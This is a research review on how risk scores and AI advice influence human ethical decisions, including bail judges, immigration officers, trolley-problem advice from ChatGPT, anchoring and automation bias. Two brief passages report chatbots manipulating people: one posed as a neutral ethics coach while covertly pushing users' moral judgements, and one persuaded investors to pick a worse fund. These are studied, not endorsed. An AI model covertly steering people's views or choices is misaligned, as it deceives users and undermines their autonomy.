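Domin and Klawitter (2025), in *The Impact of AI Risk Scores on Business Managers' Ethical Decision-Making*, tested the effect of a warning's form when the ethical issue is obvious. They analysed answers from 955 people with business management experience, recruited online. Each imagined working for a company that had spent a lot of time and money on an AI system for a client. Some read that the technology team considered the system to have "too much ethical risk", and that company policy prohibited releasing such a system. Others read that it had a risk score of 25 per cent, and that policy prohibited releasing any system with a score above 20.

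Participants then rated how likely they were to let the client use the system, from 1 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely). The average was 4.65 with the verbal warning and 3.87 with the score. The difference is clear but modest, at about 0.3 standard deviations. The study found no evidence that it depended on whether the imaginary system screened students, job applicants or people claiming benefits.

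The score alone may not explain the difference, because the group that saw it also had a numerical limit and could see that the system exceeded it. The other group had to interpret "too much". Of those with the verbal warning, 47 per cent explained their answer by saying that the risk was close enough to the company's threshold, compared with 25 per cent of those with the score. A precise limit seems to have made it harder to find excuses. The researchers also excluded 145 people who failed checks of whether they had noticed key details. One of these checks applied only to the group with the score, so the remaining groups may not have been fully comparable.

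Both groups received a warning against release, so the experiment doesn't show how much the warning itself influenced managers. It also doesn't show what they would do if the score were wrong. If a precise number makes a justified warning more effective, a score of 15 per cent might also reassure a manager about a system she would otherwise have questioned. In the recruiter's case, "retention risk 25 per cent, limit 20" might do more to discourage her from appointing B than a vague remark about the career gap would, whether or not the calculation was sound.

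*Robots in the moral loop* examined advice from an adviser that military cadets already knew. Sixty-two American cadets, averaging 19 years old, worked in command exercises for three months with either a humanoid robot or a human assistant. They then faced an imaginary war with five options. Saving all the civilians would lead to about six million deaths in total, sacrificing all the civilians to save the soldiers would lead to about four million, and three compromises lay in between. The cadets were training for a profession in which such choices can arise, but few had any experience of making them.

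The adviser first recommended the option with the fewest deaths, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The share who changed was almost identical with the robot adviser (20 of 41) and the human adviser (10 of 21), but with groups this small, the true difference could be as large as about 25 percentage points in either direction. Several cadets who had worked with the robot wrote that they didn't trust a computer's morals.

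The same adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 changed their answer again. Sixteen returned to their original answer. About a third of all the cadets finished with a more protective answer than their first, and only one with a less protective answer. The second recommendation may have had more influence because it was closer to what most cadets already believed, or because it came last. Every cadet received the advice in the same order, so the study can't separate these explanations. It does suggest that a person can change a grave judgement twice within one questionnaire, even after training beside the adviser for months and knowing that the issue is ethical.

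## Do recommendations change decisions in real institutions?

Courts provide some of the clearest evidence about real decisions. Judges have full authority to reject a risk tool's recommendation, and the decision is an ethical one because it can put someone in jail before they have been convicted. Courts also record both the tool's advice and the judge's decision, so researchers can study thousands of decisions that would have been made without the study.

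Much of this research concerns bail in the United States. After an arrest, a judge sets the conditions for leaving jail before trial. With money bail, the defendant must post money before release, and many who can't pay stay in jail. A stricter judge releases fewer people who go on to offend, but also jails more who would have returned to court and committed no crime. Predictions can't settle how many errors of one kind are worth accepting to avoid one of the other.

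### A recommendation added to a prediction

A prediction of what is likely to happen is different from a recommendation about what to do. The recruiter's software might predict a 30 per cent chance that applicant B will leave within a year. Whether that is a reason to reject B depends on how much the firm minds having to replace an electrician or turning a good one away. Many systems present the prediction and the recommendation together, so comparing decisions with and without the system can't show which of them affected the decisions.

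Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied Kentucky, where the prediction came first. From March 2011 to June 2013, the state used one version of a checklist that gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points, mostly for criminal history. Up to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 or more high. A court officer phoned the judge within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival in jail and described the case. The officer could mention the risk level but not the points, and the judge decided within a few minutes.

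On 8 June 2011, a new state law added a recommendation that judges not require money when the risk was low or moderate. High-risk cases carried no recommendation. A judge could override the advice by giving a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. The law did not change how the checklist worked.

The recommendation added a value judgement to the checklist's predictions. About 90 per cent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting lenient bail (release without money) in only 32 per cent. Recommending lenient bail for scores below 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. The legislature recommended it for scores below 14 because it wanted fewer people in jail, but the same predictions could have been used with either cutoff.

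### How much did bail decisions change?

Albright analysed about 131,000 cases. The law also required police to stop arresting people for many minor offences, so she excluded those offences to keep the cases before and after June 2011 comparable.

Before the law, judges granted lenient bail in 31 per cent of the low- and moderate-risk cases in the study's main comparison. Afterwards the rate rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, an increase of about half. Lenient bail hardly changed for high-risk defendants, so judges had not become more lenient towards everyone. The rise appeared at every score from 0 to 13.

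Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk, who had almost the same score. Judges were already more lenient below the line before the law, partly because "moderate" sounds better than "high" and partly because fewer of those defendants had a previous felony conviction, so only the increase in the gap after June 2011 can be due to the law. The line between low and moderate risk provides a check, because the risk level changes there but the recommendation doesn't.

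| Line between | What differs for the judge | Gap in lenient bail before the law | Gap after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and moderate risk | Risk level | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Moderate and high risk | Risk level and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |

At the upper cutoff, the gap grew by 6.2 percentage points. Judges granted lenient bail to only 16 per cent of defendants who scored 14 points, so the change is an increase of nearly 40 per cent for marginal cases.

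### Was it the recommendation or the prediction?

The 6.2 points may include some effect of the prediction, because in some cases the new law introduced the prediction and the recommendation together. Before June 2011, officers could leave the risk level out of the phone call, but the new law required judges to consider it.

Albright used the lower line to estimate how often judges were already using the risk level before the law. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points afterwards. If judges respond to a risk level in the same way whenever they use it, the earlier gap should equal the later one multiplied by the share of cases in which they already used it. That share is 7.9 / 9.9, or about 80 per cent.

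In the other 20 per cent of cases, judges at the upper line may have been responding to the newly introduced words "moderate" and "high". The effect of those words was at most 8.1 points (6.5 / 0.80), because an effect that large would explain the whole gap before the law. The words therefore account for at most 1.6 points of the increase (20 per cent of 8.1). This leaves between 4.6 and 6.2 points for the recommendation, a rise of roughly 30 to 40 per cent in lenient bail for marginal cases.

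This range does not include ordinary sampling error, and the data from before the law cover less than three months. The range also depends heavily on the estimate of 80 per cent. If judges had used the risk levels in only half of cases, the same calculation would allow the recommendation's effect to be zero.

A second test makes that unlikely. Albright looked at people charged only with a misdemeanour who had a score of 0. A judge who hears that a defendant has no record and no pending case learns little from the label "low risk". The share of these cases given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent. Together, the two tests are good evidence that the recommendations changed judges' decisions even when they gave them almost no new information about the defendant.

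However, state law backed the recommendation, and judges had to give a reason for rejecting it. No judges in the study received it without the legal backing or without having to give reasons, so the study can't show how much the same suggestion from a software company would have influenced them.

### Does fear of blame explain the change?

Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation to release someone can put some of the blame for a bad outcome on whoever made the recommendation. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can prove that a person she jailed would have behaved well.

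In Albright's model, the judge chooses the type of bail that she expects to harm her reputation less. The expected harm from lenient bail is the chance of misconduct multiplied by the blame for it, and the expected harm from money bail is the chance that the defendant stays in jail multiplied by the criticism for that. For example, if the chance of misconduct is 20 per cent and the blame is 10 units, the expected harm from lenient bail is 2. If the chance of jail is 50 per cent and the criticism is 3 units, the expected harm from money bail is 1.5, so the judge chooses money bail. A recommendation that reduces the blame from 10 to 7 units lowers the expected harm from lenient bail to 1.4. The judge then releases the defendant on lenient bail, although her estimate of his risk has not changed.

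The results fit this model, and they count against the idea that recommendations matter only because they convey risk. But judges might also have followed the recommendations because they felt bound to respect the legislature, found it easier to agree than to give a reason, or had come to think that the legislature was right about money bail. In the last case, the advice would have changed their ethical judgement, whereas in Albright's model it changes only their decisions. Court records can't show which of these explanations is right. Evidence that judges followed the recommendation more closely just before an election would point more specifically to blame.

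Later events in Kentucky don't quite fit the blame explanation. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) studied the same law over a longer period and found that its effects eroded as judges returned to their old habits. According to The Intercept (2020), release without money bail initially rose by 13 percentage points, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by early 2016. The law should still have given judges some protection from blame. Perhaps it protected them less than they had hoped, or perhaps the reform had lost its novelty. In mid-2013, Kentucky also stopped using the version of the checklist that Albright studied, which may have contributed.

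Stevenson found that bail decisions changed a lot, but the number of people released before trial rose only slightly. Some defendants would have paid money bail anyway, so dropping the requirement doesn't always change whether they are in jail before trial. More people also missed court dates or committed crimes while on release.

The evidence on racial disparities is conflicting. Stevenson found no effect on disparities in detention after allowing for different trends across Kentucky's regions. Other research on Kentucky found that disparities grew because judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. How the studies handled regional trends may explain part of the disagreement.

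### What happened when "release" disappeared from the screen

American immigration officers use a similar tool to decide whether to detain people while their cases proceed. Until June 2017, it could recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor. The ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* reported that the government then removed "release" to bring the tool into line with an executive order.

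*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions just before and just after the change. Releases fell from about 10 to about 5 per cent of decisions. The tool now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten, but officers rejected that recommendation only slightly more often than before. If they had held firm views about who should go free, they could have kept the release rate at about 10 per cent by overriding the tool more often. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release.

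This effect looks larger than the one in Kentucky, but it is harder to interpret. The government changed the tool's risk scores at the same time, and Hausman couldn't separate the effects of the two changes. Officers may also have read the missing option as an instruction from their superiors. But President Trump had signed the executive order months earlier, so the order alone doesn't explain a sudden drop in June.

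### Judges who often say no

Judges override risk tools much more often than these officers did. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States. The judges rejected 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain.

The release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detain. The risk score on the judge's report also rose from 5 to 6 there, so the drop combines the effects of the score and the recommendation.

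A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives a cleaner estimate of their combined effect. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, had chance determine in which cases the judge saw the output of a tool called the Public Safety Assessment. It contained risk scores and a recommendation for or against cash bail. The researchers also knew what the tool recommended in the cases where the judge didn't see it. Seeing the output raised agreement with the tool by 5.6 percentage points, from about 70 to 75.5 per cent. Their counts also show what happened in each direction:

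| The tool's recommendation | Cash bail when the judge didn't see it | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| No cash bail | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| All cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The total hardly moved because the two shifts nearly cancelled out. A court that looked only at its overall use of cash bail would have concluded that the tool made no difference. The separate estimates are rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 16 points for the increase in the first row and an interval that just includes zero for the fall in the second row.

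### Were the overrides any good?

Angelova and colleagues also asked whether judges improved on the tool when they overrode it. They compared each judge with a hypothetical system that released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest risk scores. This prevents a judge from looking worse merely for being more lenient. Nobody can observe how detained people would have behaved on release, so the researchers estimated it from the records of judges who released nearly everyone in a given risk group. This was possible because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random.

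On average, the judges' discretion increased the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The better judges were about as experienced as the rest and overrode the tool about as often. They seem to have made better use of facts the tool left out. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence.

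In Wisconsin, by contrast, the tool on its own did worse than the judges, because following it would have meant cash bail for more people who wouldn't have offended. The two studies looked at different tools and courts, and they also made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the tool's cut-off to match each judge's release rate, which tests how well the tool ranks defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the recommendations as they stood, including their cut-off. A tool can rank people well and still give poor advice if its cut-off is too strict.

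### Judges who ignored a tool altogether

Pennsylvania introduced a risk tool for sentencing in July 2020. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) reports interviews with 15 of the state's criminal judges. Only two consulted the tool regularly, and neither could recall it ever affecting a decision. Judges who agreed to an interview probably knew more about the tool than most. The state sentencing commission's data also showed no change in the behaviour the tool was meant to influence.

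The judges' reasons had less to do with distrust of algorithms than with this tool and how the state had introduced it. After years of public criticism, the commission had hidden the risk score from judges. If a defendant was at low or high risk, a small box on a form showed the words "Additional Information", but not which risk it was. This meant the judge was advised to order a background report, which could take 60 days or more and often contained facts the judge could get by talking to the defendant. Some judges didn't know where to find the box, and one phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check that the tool existed.

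Many judges also worried about bias or overlooking the individual in each case, but these were usually secondary reasons. Several who liked other risk tools ignored this one.

Pennsylvania's results probably differed from Kentucky's because its judges were under less pressure to follow the advice. In Kentucky, an officer was on the phone, the law named a specific decision, and judges had to give a reason for disagreeing. In Pennsylvania, a judge could ignore the advice without noticing, and following it would have given her little protection if a sentence turned out badly.

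### Are the effects "at most modest"?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk tools in criminal justice and concluded that the tools have had "at most modest" effects on bail and sentencing. They found that judges often overrode the tools and showed little sign of relying on them too much. The influence of a sentencing tool declined over time in Virginia, as it did in Kentucky.

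Part of the disagreement with Albright is about how to describe the numbers. Her estimate for marginal cases is a large relative increase, but only about five extra lenient decisions per 100 defendants. One can reasonably call that modest, although it matters a great deal to the defendants affected.

The review also gives most weight to whether the tools improved decisions. It describes the Wisconsin trial as a null result because error rates didn't change. That is a fair description of the judges' accuracy, but their decisions did move towards the tool's advice, so the trial is a positive result on influence.

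The review omits the studies by Albright and Hausman, which provide some of the strongest evidence that recommendations matter. It cites an earlier analysis of 22 observational studies in which risk tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37 per cent. That would lower an incarceration rate of 50 per cent to about 39 per cent, a meaningful reduction. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are right not to rely on the figure.

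### What carries over to a firm?

Hiring software can record its advice, as courts do, so the recruiter may have to explain a bad appointment that she made against it. Rejection is already the safer choice for her, because people see a bad appointment but never find out that a rejected applicant would have done well. In Albright's model, a recommendation to appoint B would make the recruiter more willing to take the risk, while a recommendation to reject B would make appointing B even riskier for her.

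A recruiter is less independent than a judge. Her boss can overrule her, set her targets and decide her bonus, so her position is closer to that of the immigration officers. They rejected well over half of the tool's recommendations to release but almost none of its recommendations to detain, while the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did the reverse. If the difference is due to the officers' place in a hierarchy, advice may have more influence in a firm than in a court, especially when it matches what senior managers are known to want. But a software company's default settings lack the authority of a state law, so a manager may feel free to ignore them until her employer adopts them as policy.

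Firms also don't publish their decisions. Kentucky's legislature debated its cut-off and passed it into law, and Albright later used court records to measure the effect. An employer could lower the limit for "retention risk" from 20 to 15 per cent in an afternoon without telling the recruiters or the applicants. Recruiters would still have the final say on every vacancy, and B would have no way to find out that the limit had changed.

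## Why would advice that can be refused still have influence?

Suppose the software recommends applicant A, and the recruiter appoints A although she was free to choose B. She may have learned something useful from the recommendation, or she may have used it as an excuse to do what she already wanted. Researchers can't separate such explanations by comparing how often recruiters choose A with and without the recommendation, because they all predict that more recruiters will choose A with it. Researchers need cases in which the explanations predict different results.

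How the advice influences the manager also affects whether that influence is welcome. Advice can improve her judgement by giving her facts or reasons that she can check and weigh. For example, the software may show that B's licence has expired, and she may confirm this and appoint A. Advice bypasses her judgement if it changes her decision without giving her anything to weigh, as when she appoints A because A's name was at the top of the screen. She might still get the better electrician, but she would have appointed the worse one if the software had listed that name first.

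### Information and reasons

People may treat advice as evidence. If they do, they should follow it more often when it comes with a good argument, and when the adviser seems to know the subject. This explanation would be weaker if a bare recommendation had just as much influence as one with reasons.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested this with the "bridge" version of the trolley problem. They took two ChatGPT answers from their earlier experiment, one for pushing the stranger off the bridge and one against. Each contained one sentence of clear advice and several of argument. Some participants read the whole answer, and others read only the advice. The researchers attributed the text either to ChatGPT or to a moral adviser. The table shows what share of the 1,269 participants then judged that pushing the stranger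 was right.

| Adviser | Argument included? | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% | 59 |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 |

The advice had a very large effect, but including an argument did not increase it. Averaged over the two advisers, the effect was 6 or 7 percentage points smaller with an argument than without one. The percentages imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 16 points smaller to 3 points larger, so the argument can't have helped much. The researchers found no significant difference between the two advisers either. The moral adviser's effect was about 10 points larger on average, which is borderline significant if one pools the answers with and without an argument.

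Participants found advice more plausible when it came with an argument, but they were no more likely to follow it. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated the plausibility of ChatGPT's advice at 3.95 with an argument and 3.29 without. For the moral adviser, the ratings were 3.76 and 3.12.

However, readers can easily work out the main arguments in the bridge dilemma for themselves. Someone told that pushing the stranger is right can see that five lives are more than one, and someone told that it is wrong can see that pushing means killing a person. But a recruiter who reads only "reject B" can't guess that B's licence has expired. Reasons may therefore matter more when they contain facts that the manager lacks. The arguments given with the advice also came from a 2022 model, and current models argue much better. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* reports that an AI's reasons did increase its influence,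 although the measure in that experiment is hard to interpret.

### Do people prefer advisers who share their reasons?

A November 2026 experiment seems at first to show that people care a great deal about reasons. For *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and used the answers to build three AI advisers for each person. The participants then read the advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare for a work presentation.

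For someone who valued caring for others above achievement, one adviser recommended going to the party to show that she cared about her friend. The second also recommended going, but to strengthen her reputation. The third recommended staying at home, saying that caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself. The table shows which adviser participants said they would want to ask about a similar decision.

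| Recommendation fits the person's values? | Reasons fit the person's values? | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 31% |
| Yes | No | 29% |
| No | Yes | 40% |

Park and colleagues suggest that people may welcome a different recommendation if it starts from values they hold. A simpler explanation is that participants ignored the reasons and chose an adviser that recommended the option they preferred. Two of the advisers always recommended the same option, and only one recommended the alternative. The researchers inferred from the questionnaire which option a person's values favoured, but people don't always choose that option. If participants preferred the alternative 40 per cent of the time, the only adviser to recommend it would get 40 per cent of the choices and the other two about 30 per cent each, which is almost exactly what happened.

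The clearest test of whether reasons matter compares the two advisers that made the same recommendation. The shares of people who wanted to ask each one differed by 2 percentage points, which was not significant. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the finding that arguments added nothing in the bridge dilemma. Even a larger difference might not have contradicted it, because a person may prefer an adviser without changing her mind about what is right.

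### A way out of a hard choice

Krügel and colleagues conclude that people use advice as an easy way out of a moral dilemma. Choosing between two bad options is unpleasant, and adopting someone else's answer ends the discomfort. If this is right, advice should most influence people who feel torn, and giving reasons for it should make little difference. The explanation would be wrong if advice swayed people with firm views as much as people who were undecided.

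The researchers reached this conclusion mainly by ruling out the arguments as the cause. They used only one dilemma, so they couldn't compare hard choices with easy ones. A bare recommendation could also have worked in other ways, such as by suggesting what most people would accept.

In a later part of the November 2026 experiment, participants could decline to consult any of the advisers about a new task. Those whose competing values were most evenly balanced declined 5 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for those who clearly put one value above the other. This gives some indirect support to the idea that people who are torn want advice because it relieves them of the choice. But they also have the most to learn from a good reason, so they may want the information instead.

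Two earlier results count against the idea that people will follow any advice that ends a dilemma. In the friend-and-stranger experiments, a convicted criminal's advice had no detectable influence, although it would have ended the dilemma as quickly as anyone else's. In Wolff's first study, deontological advice shifted people's choices, but utilitarian advice barely did.

Krügel and colleagues also argue that people follow advice first and find reasons for it afterwards. Among participants who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated its author's moral authority lower than the others did, but rated the same words as more plausible (4.31 against 3.79 when the advice included an argument, and 3.49 against 3.13 when it didn't). The researchers argue that these people couldn't justify their choice as deferring to an authority, so they told themselves that the advice made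 sense.

This comparison leaves out everyone who rejected the advice. If people need more convincing before they follow a chatbot, those who follow it will tend to be the ones who found its advice plausible. Among all participants, the difference in plausibility between the two advisers was only 0.19 points with an argument and 0.17 without. The ratings therefore don't show whether participants found the advice plausible before or after deciding to follow it.

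### Anchoring on a number

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number or option one sees, even if it is irrelevant. A recruiter who reads "retention risk 40 per cent" may start from 40 and adjust too little for what she knows about B. The best test is to show people a number that contains no information. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a study by Englich and colleagues (2006) in which legal professionals threw two dice before deciding on a sentence. The sentences moved towards the number on the dice, even though that number could hardly have given anyone a reason or an excuse to change them.

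Real advice usually contains information, which makes anchoring harder to detect. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate for each image. In a statistical model of their final answers, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the specialist's own earlier estimate a weight of 0.55.

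Rosbach and colleagues interpret the weight the specialists gave the AI's estimates as a moderate anchoring effect. But the AI also made the specialists more accurate, reducing their average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit. Averaging two imperfect estimates often reduces error, so the weight alone can't show whether the AI's number merely anchored the specialists or gave them useful information.

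A field experiment in college admissions separates the two better, because much of the variation in its scores was arbitrary. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, trained two models on slightly different past data from a selective American university. Both models scored applicants from 1 to 10 and were about equally accurate, but their scores differed for 73 per cent of the 19,545 applicants. Admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random. If the officers anchored on the score, they should have admitted more applicants when they saw the higher one.

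Showing the higher score raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 1.1. The experiment rules out a large effect but not one that would matter to applicants. The university admitted only about 4 per cent of those whose scores differed, so a rise of 1.1 points would have increased their chances by about a quarter.

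This result is also evidence against the idea that officers relied on the score as information, since they could not have known that a different model would have given a different number. They could read essays and recommendation letters, and the score was a prediction without a recommended decision. A recruiter comparing two short CVs has less information to weigh against the software's number.

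### Automation bias and time pressure

A busy recruiter may accept a recommendation because checking it takes effort. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias. It can lead her to act on bad advice or to miss a problem that the software failed to flag. If this explanation is right, people should make more of these mistakes when time is short or when disagreeing takes extra work.

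Rosbach and colleagues gave the pathologists a ten-second countdown for half of the images. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25 per cent, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted assessments, or about 7 per cent, a pathologist who had been correct alone switched to the wrong side after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. Nineteen of these switches happened with the countdown and 19 without, so time pressure did not make them more common.

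The average error in those cases was larger with the countdown (27.8 points against 19.4), but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence is stronger that the specialists relied more on the AI when they were short of time. It is unclear how many of the 38 mistakes the AI caused, because nobody repeated the task without it, and some specialists would probably have given a different answer two weeks later anyway.

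Other research on time pressure is mixed, but the evidence about effort is clearer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra work or when they viewed AI favourably. This supports the worry that a manager will accept a recommendation if overriding it requires a written justification.

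People who know the work seem less prone to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four had specialists doing tasks that fitted their jobs. Many of the others used online workers who had no stake in the result and benefit most from finishing quickly.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined decisions by child-welfare staff who sometimes saw an incorrect risk score. The staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They evidently used other information about the family to notice the problem.

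Haste probably doesn't explain the results in the bridge dilemma, where participants had only one short story to consider. Ethical cases may also be harder to check than medical ones. A pathologist can look at the image again, but a recruiter checking whether "retention risk" describes B fairly has to find out why B stopped working.

### A justification for what the person wanted

Suppose the recruiter thinks B is the better electrician, but B can't start for two months and she would rather not wait. She thinks the delay is a poor reason to reject B. If the system recommends A, she can take the convenient option without feeling that she has been unfair, even if she still thinks B is better.

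If advice works in this way, it should have more influence when it favours a tempting option than when it opposes one, and little influence where nobody is tempted. The die-roll experiment fits this prediction, since advice to lie raised the reported numbers while advice to be honest had no detectable effect. *The impact of intelligent decision-support systems on humans' ethical decision-making* (Poszler and Lange, 2024) describes a related idea from psychology, that people accept information more readily when it suits what they already believe. On that view, a recruiter would follow the software mainly when its advice matched her own moral intuitions.

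But an excuse can't be the whole explanation. Most people reject pushing the stranger to his death in the bridge dilemma, yet a large majority of participants approved of it when advised to, even though they gained nothing by approving. In the investment experiment by Greubel and colleagues, a chatbot persuaded people to choose the worse of two funds, against their own interests.

People may use advice as an excuse to others or to themselves. In the friend-and-stranger experiments the advice was secret, so participants could only use it as an excuse to themselves. In an office, it might also protect the recruiter from blame.

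### A signal of what others accept

A manager may treat a recommendation as a clue to what other people consider acceptable. If a firm's software recommends rejecting applicants with long career gaps, a recruiter may conclude that her director would reject them too. She might then decide that this is a normal standard, or she might still disagree but follow the recommendation to avoid trouble.

This explanation predicts that the same advice will have more influence when it seems to represent a respected group or the manager's employer. If the manager only wants to avoid disapproval, it also predicts that she will follow the advice more in public than in private. The explanation would be wrong if it made no difference whom the adviser represented or who was watching.

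There is little direct evidence about managers. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, hardly anyone agreed with the AI in public but not in private, so fear of disapproval seems an unlikely reason to follow a chatbot that represents nobody. It is a more likely reason to follow software that an employer chose.

Researchers could test this by giving managers the same recommendation, but telling a random half that the board had approved the rule behind it and the other half that the vendor had set the rule as a default. If the recommendation had more influence on managers who were told of the board's approval, they would be responding partly to what they thought the firm wanted.

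### Framing the case

Software can also influence a decision without recommending anything, because it determines which applicants appear on the first screen and how much the recruiter learns about them. The label "retention risk", for example, hides the reason for B's career gap.

If framing explains why advice has influence, changing what is on the screen should change managers' decisions about the same applicants, even when there is no recommendation. It should also change which issues and options managers mention when they explain their decisions.

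Poszler and Lange cite an experiment by Ebrahimi and Hassanein (2021) in which users of a data-analysis tool were better at recognising a moral issue when the tool showed them demographic information about the people whose data they were handling. Making those people seem less distant, for instance with pictures, also increased users' motivation to act morally. Lee and colleagues describe laboratory work by Green and Chen in which risk scores changed how much weight people gave to risk compared with other considerations. A score can therefore make one consideration more prominent even if nobody recommends giving it more weight.

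Framing may improve a manager's judgement by showing her something she would have missed. But it bypasses her judgement when it leaves out something she would have wanted to consider. Such framing is particularly hard to resist because she doesn't know that anything is missing.

### Does repeated advice weaken moral skill?

A manager might also gradually lose the ability to judge ethical questions for herself, which researchers call moral deskilling. The argument draws on virtue ethics, which treats good judgement as a matter of character and habit. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that people acquire moral skill through repeated practice, as they become honest by telling the truth. A recruiter who only approves or rejects the software's choices gets less practice at working out what would be fair.

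Poszler and Lange reviewed 45 publications on how decision-support systems affect ethical decisions. They distinguish two types of system. Process-oriented systems help users reason by supplying facts, asking questions or challenging their arguments, so one might ask the recruiter why a career gap should matter. Outcome-oriented systems direct users towards an answer based on principles somebody chose in advance, and one would recommend A. Poszler and Lange expect such questions to strengthen users' ability to deliberate and such recommendations to weaken it.

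However, asking questions doesn't guarantee that a system will leave the decision to the user. The persuasive chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* had instructions to act as a neutral ethics coach, using questions and comparisons to raise matters such as foreseeable harm, the duties attached to a role and neglected alternatives. It was also instructed to push the person's rating in a particular direction without saying so, and the ratings moved that way. A conversation like this may make a manager think hard about a case while somebody else has chosen which considerations she thinks about.

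Not everyone expects a general loss of skill. Nigel Biggar, whom Poszler and Lange cite when discussing military AI, argues that people may lose some of one virtue, such as physical courage, while gaining more of another, such as prudence. A recruiter with good software might likewise get less practice at comparing CVs but more at spotting unfair rules.

Few studies have measured whether moral deskilling happens. Only five of the publications in the review were empirical, all from 2020 or later. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) also found mostly conceptual work, and one quasi-experimental classroom study that reported a modest link between AI use and students' development. This evidence does not show that managers lose moral skill.

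Experiments that last a few minutes can't show whether using advisory software causes deskilling, even if the advice strongly affects people's answers. A better test would randomly give half of a firm's new recruiters the software for a year, then ask all of them to decide the same cases without it. If the recruiters who had used the software noticed fewer unfair rules or gave poorer reasons than the others, this would be evidence of deskilling. If they only followed its advice more often, this would not be enough evidence, because they might have learned that the software was usually right.

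### How well does each explanation fit the evidence?

Several of these mechanisms can operate at once. Advice to choose A could direct the recruiter's attention to B's career gap, end a tiring comparison and give her an excuse to avoid a two-month wait. No single mechanism explains all the results so far.

| Mechanism | What it predicts | Present evidence | Effect on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
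| Information and reasons | Advice has more influence when the argument is good or the adviser is knowledgeable | Mixed. People give more weight to advisers who seem good, but arguments added nothing in the experiment by Krügel and colleagues | Improves it if the information is sound |
| A way out of a hard choice | Advice has the most influence on people who feel torn, with or without reasons | Fits the influence of bare advice, but not people's indifference to a criminal's advice. No direct test | Bypasses it |
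| Anchoring | An arbitrary number changes the answer | Dice affected legal professionals' sentences. Different scores had no detectable effect on admissions in the experiment by Lee and colleagues | Bypasses it |
| Automation bias | People miss more errors when they are short of time or when corrections take effort | Good for effort and mixed for time pressure. Weaker among specialists doing their usual work, and mostly from tasks that aren't ethical | Bypasses it |
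| Justification | Advice has more influence when it favours a tempting option | Fits the die-roll experiment, but can't explain the bridge dilemma or the choice of a worse investment | Bypasses it |
| Signal of what others accept | Influence depends on whom the adviser represents and who is watching | Little direct evidence, and none from a test with managers | Improves it if the signal is accurate and relevant, but bypasses it if the manager only wants to avoid disapproval |
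| Framing | Changing what the manager sees changes the decision, even without a recommendation | Information about the people affected increased moral awareness. Few tests with managers | Improves it by adding relevant facts, or bypasses it by hiding them |

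## Do managers feel less responsible when a system advised them?

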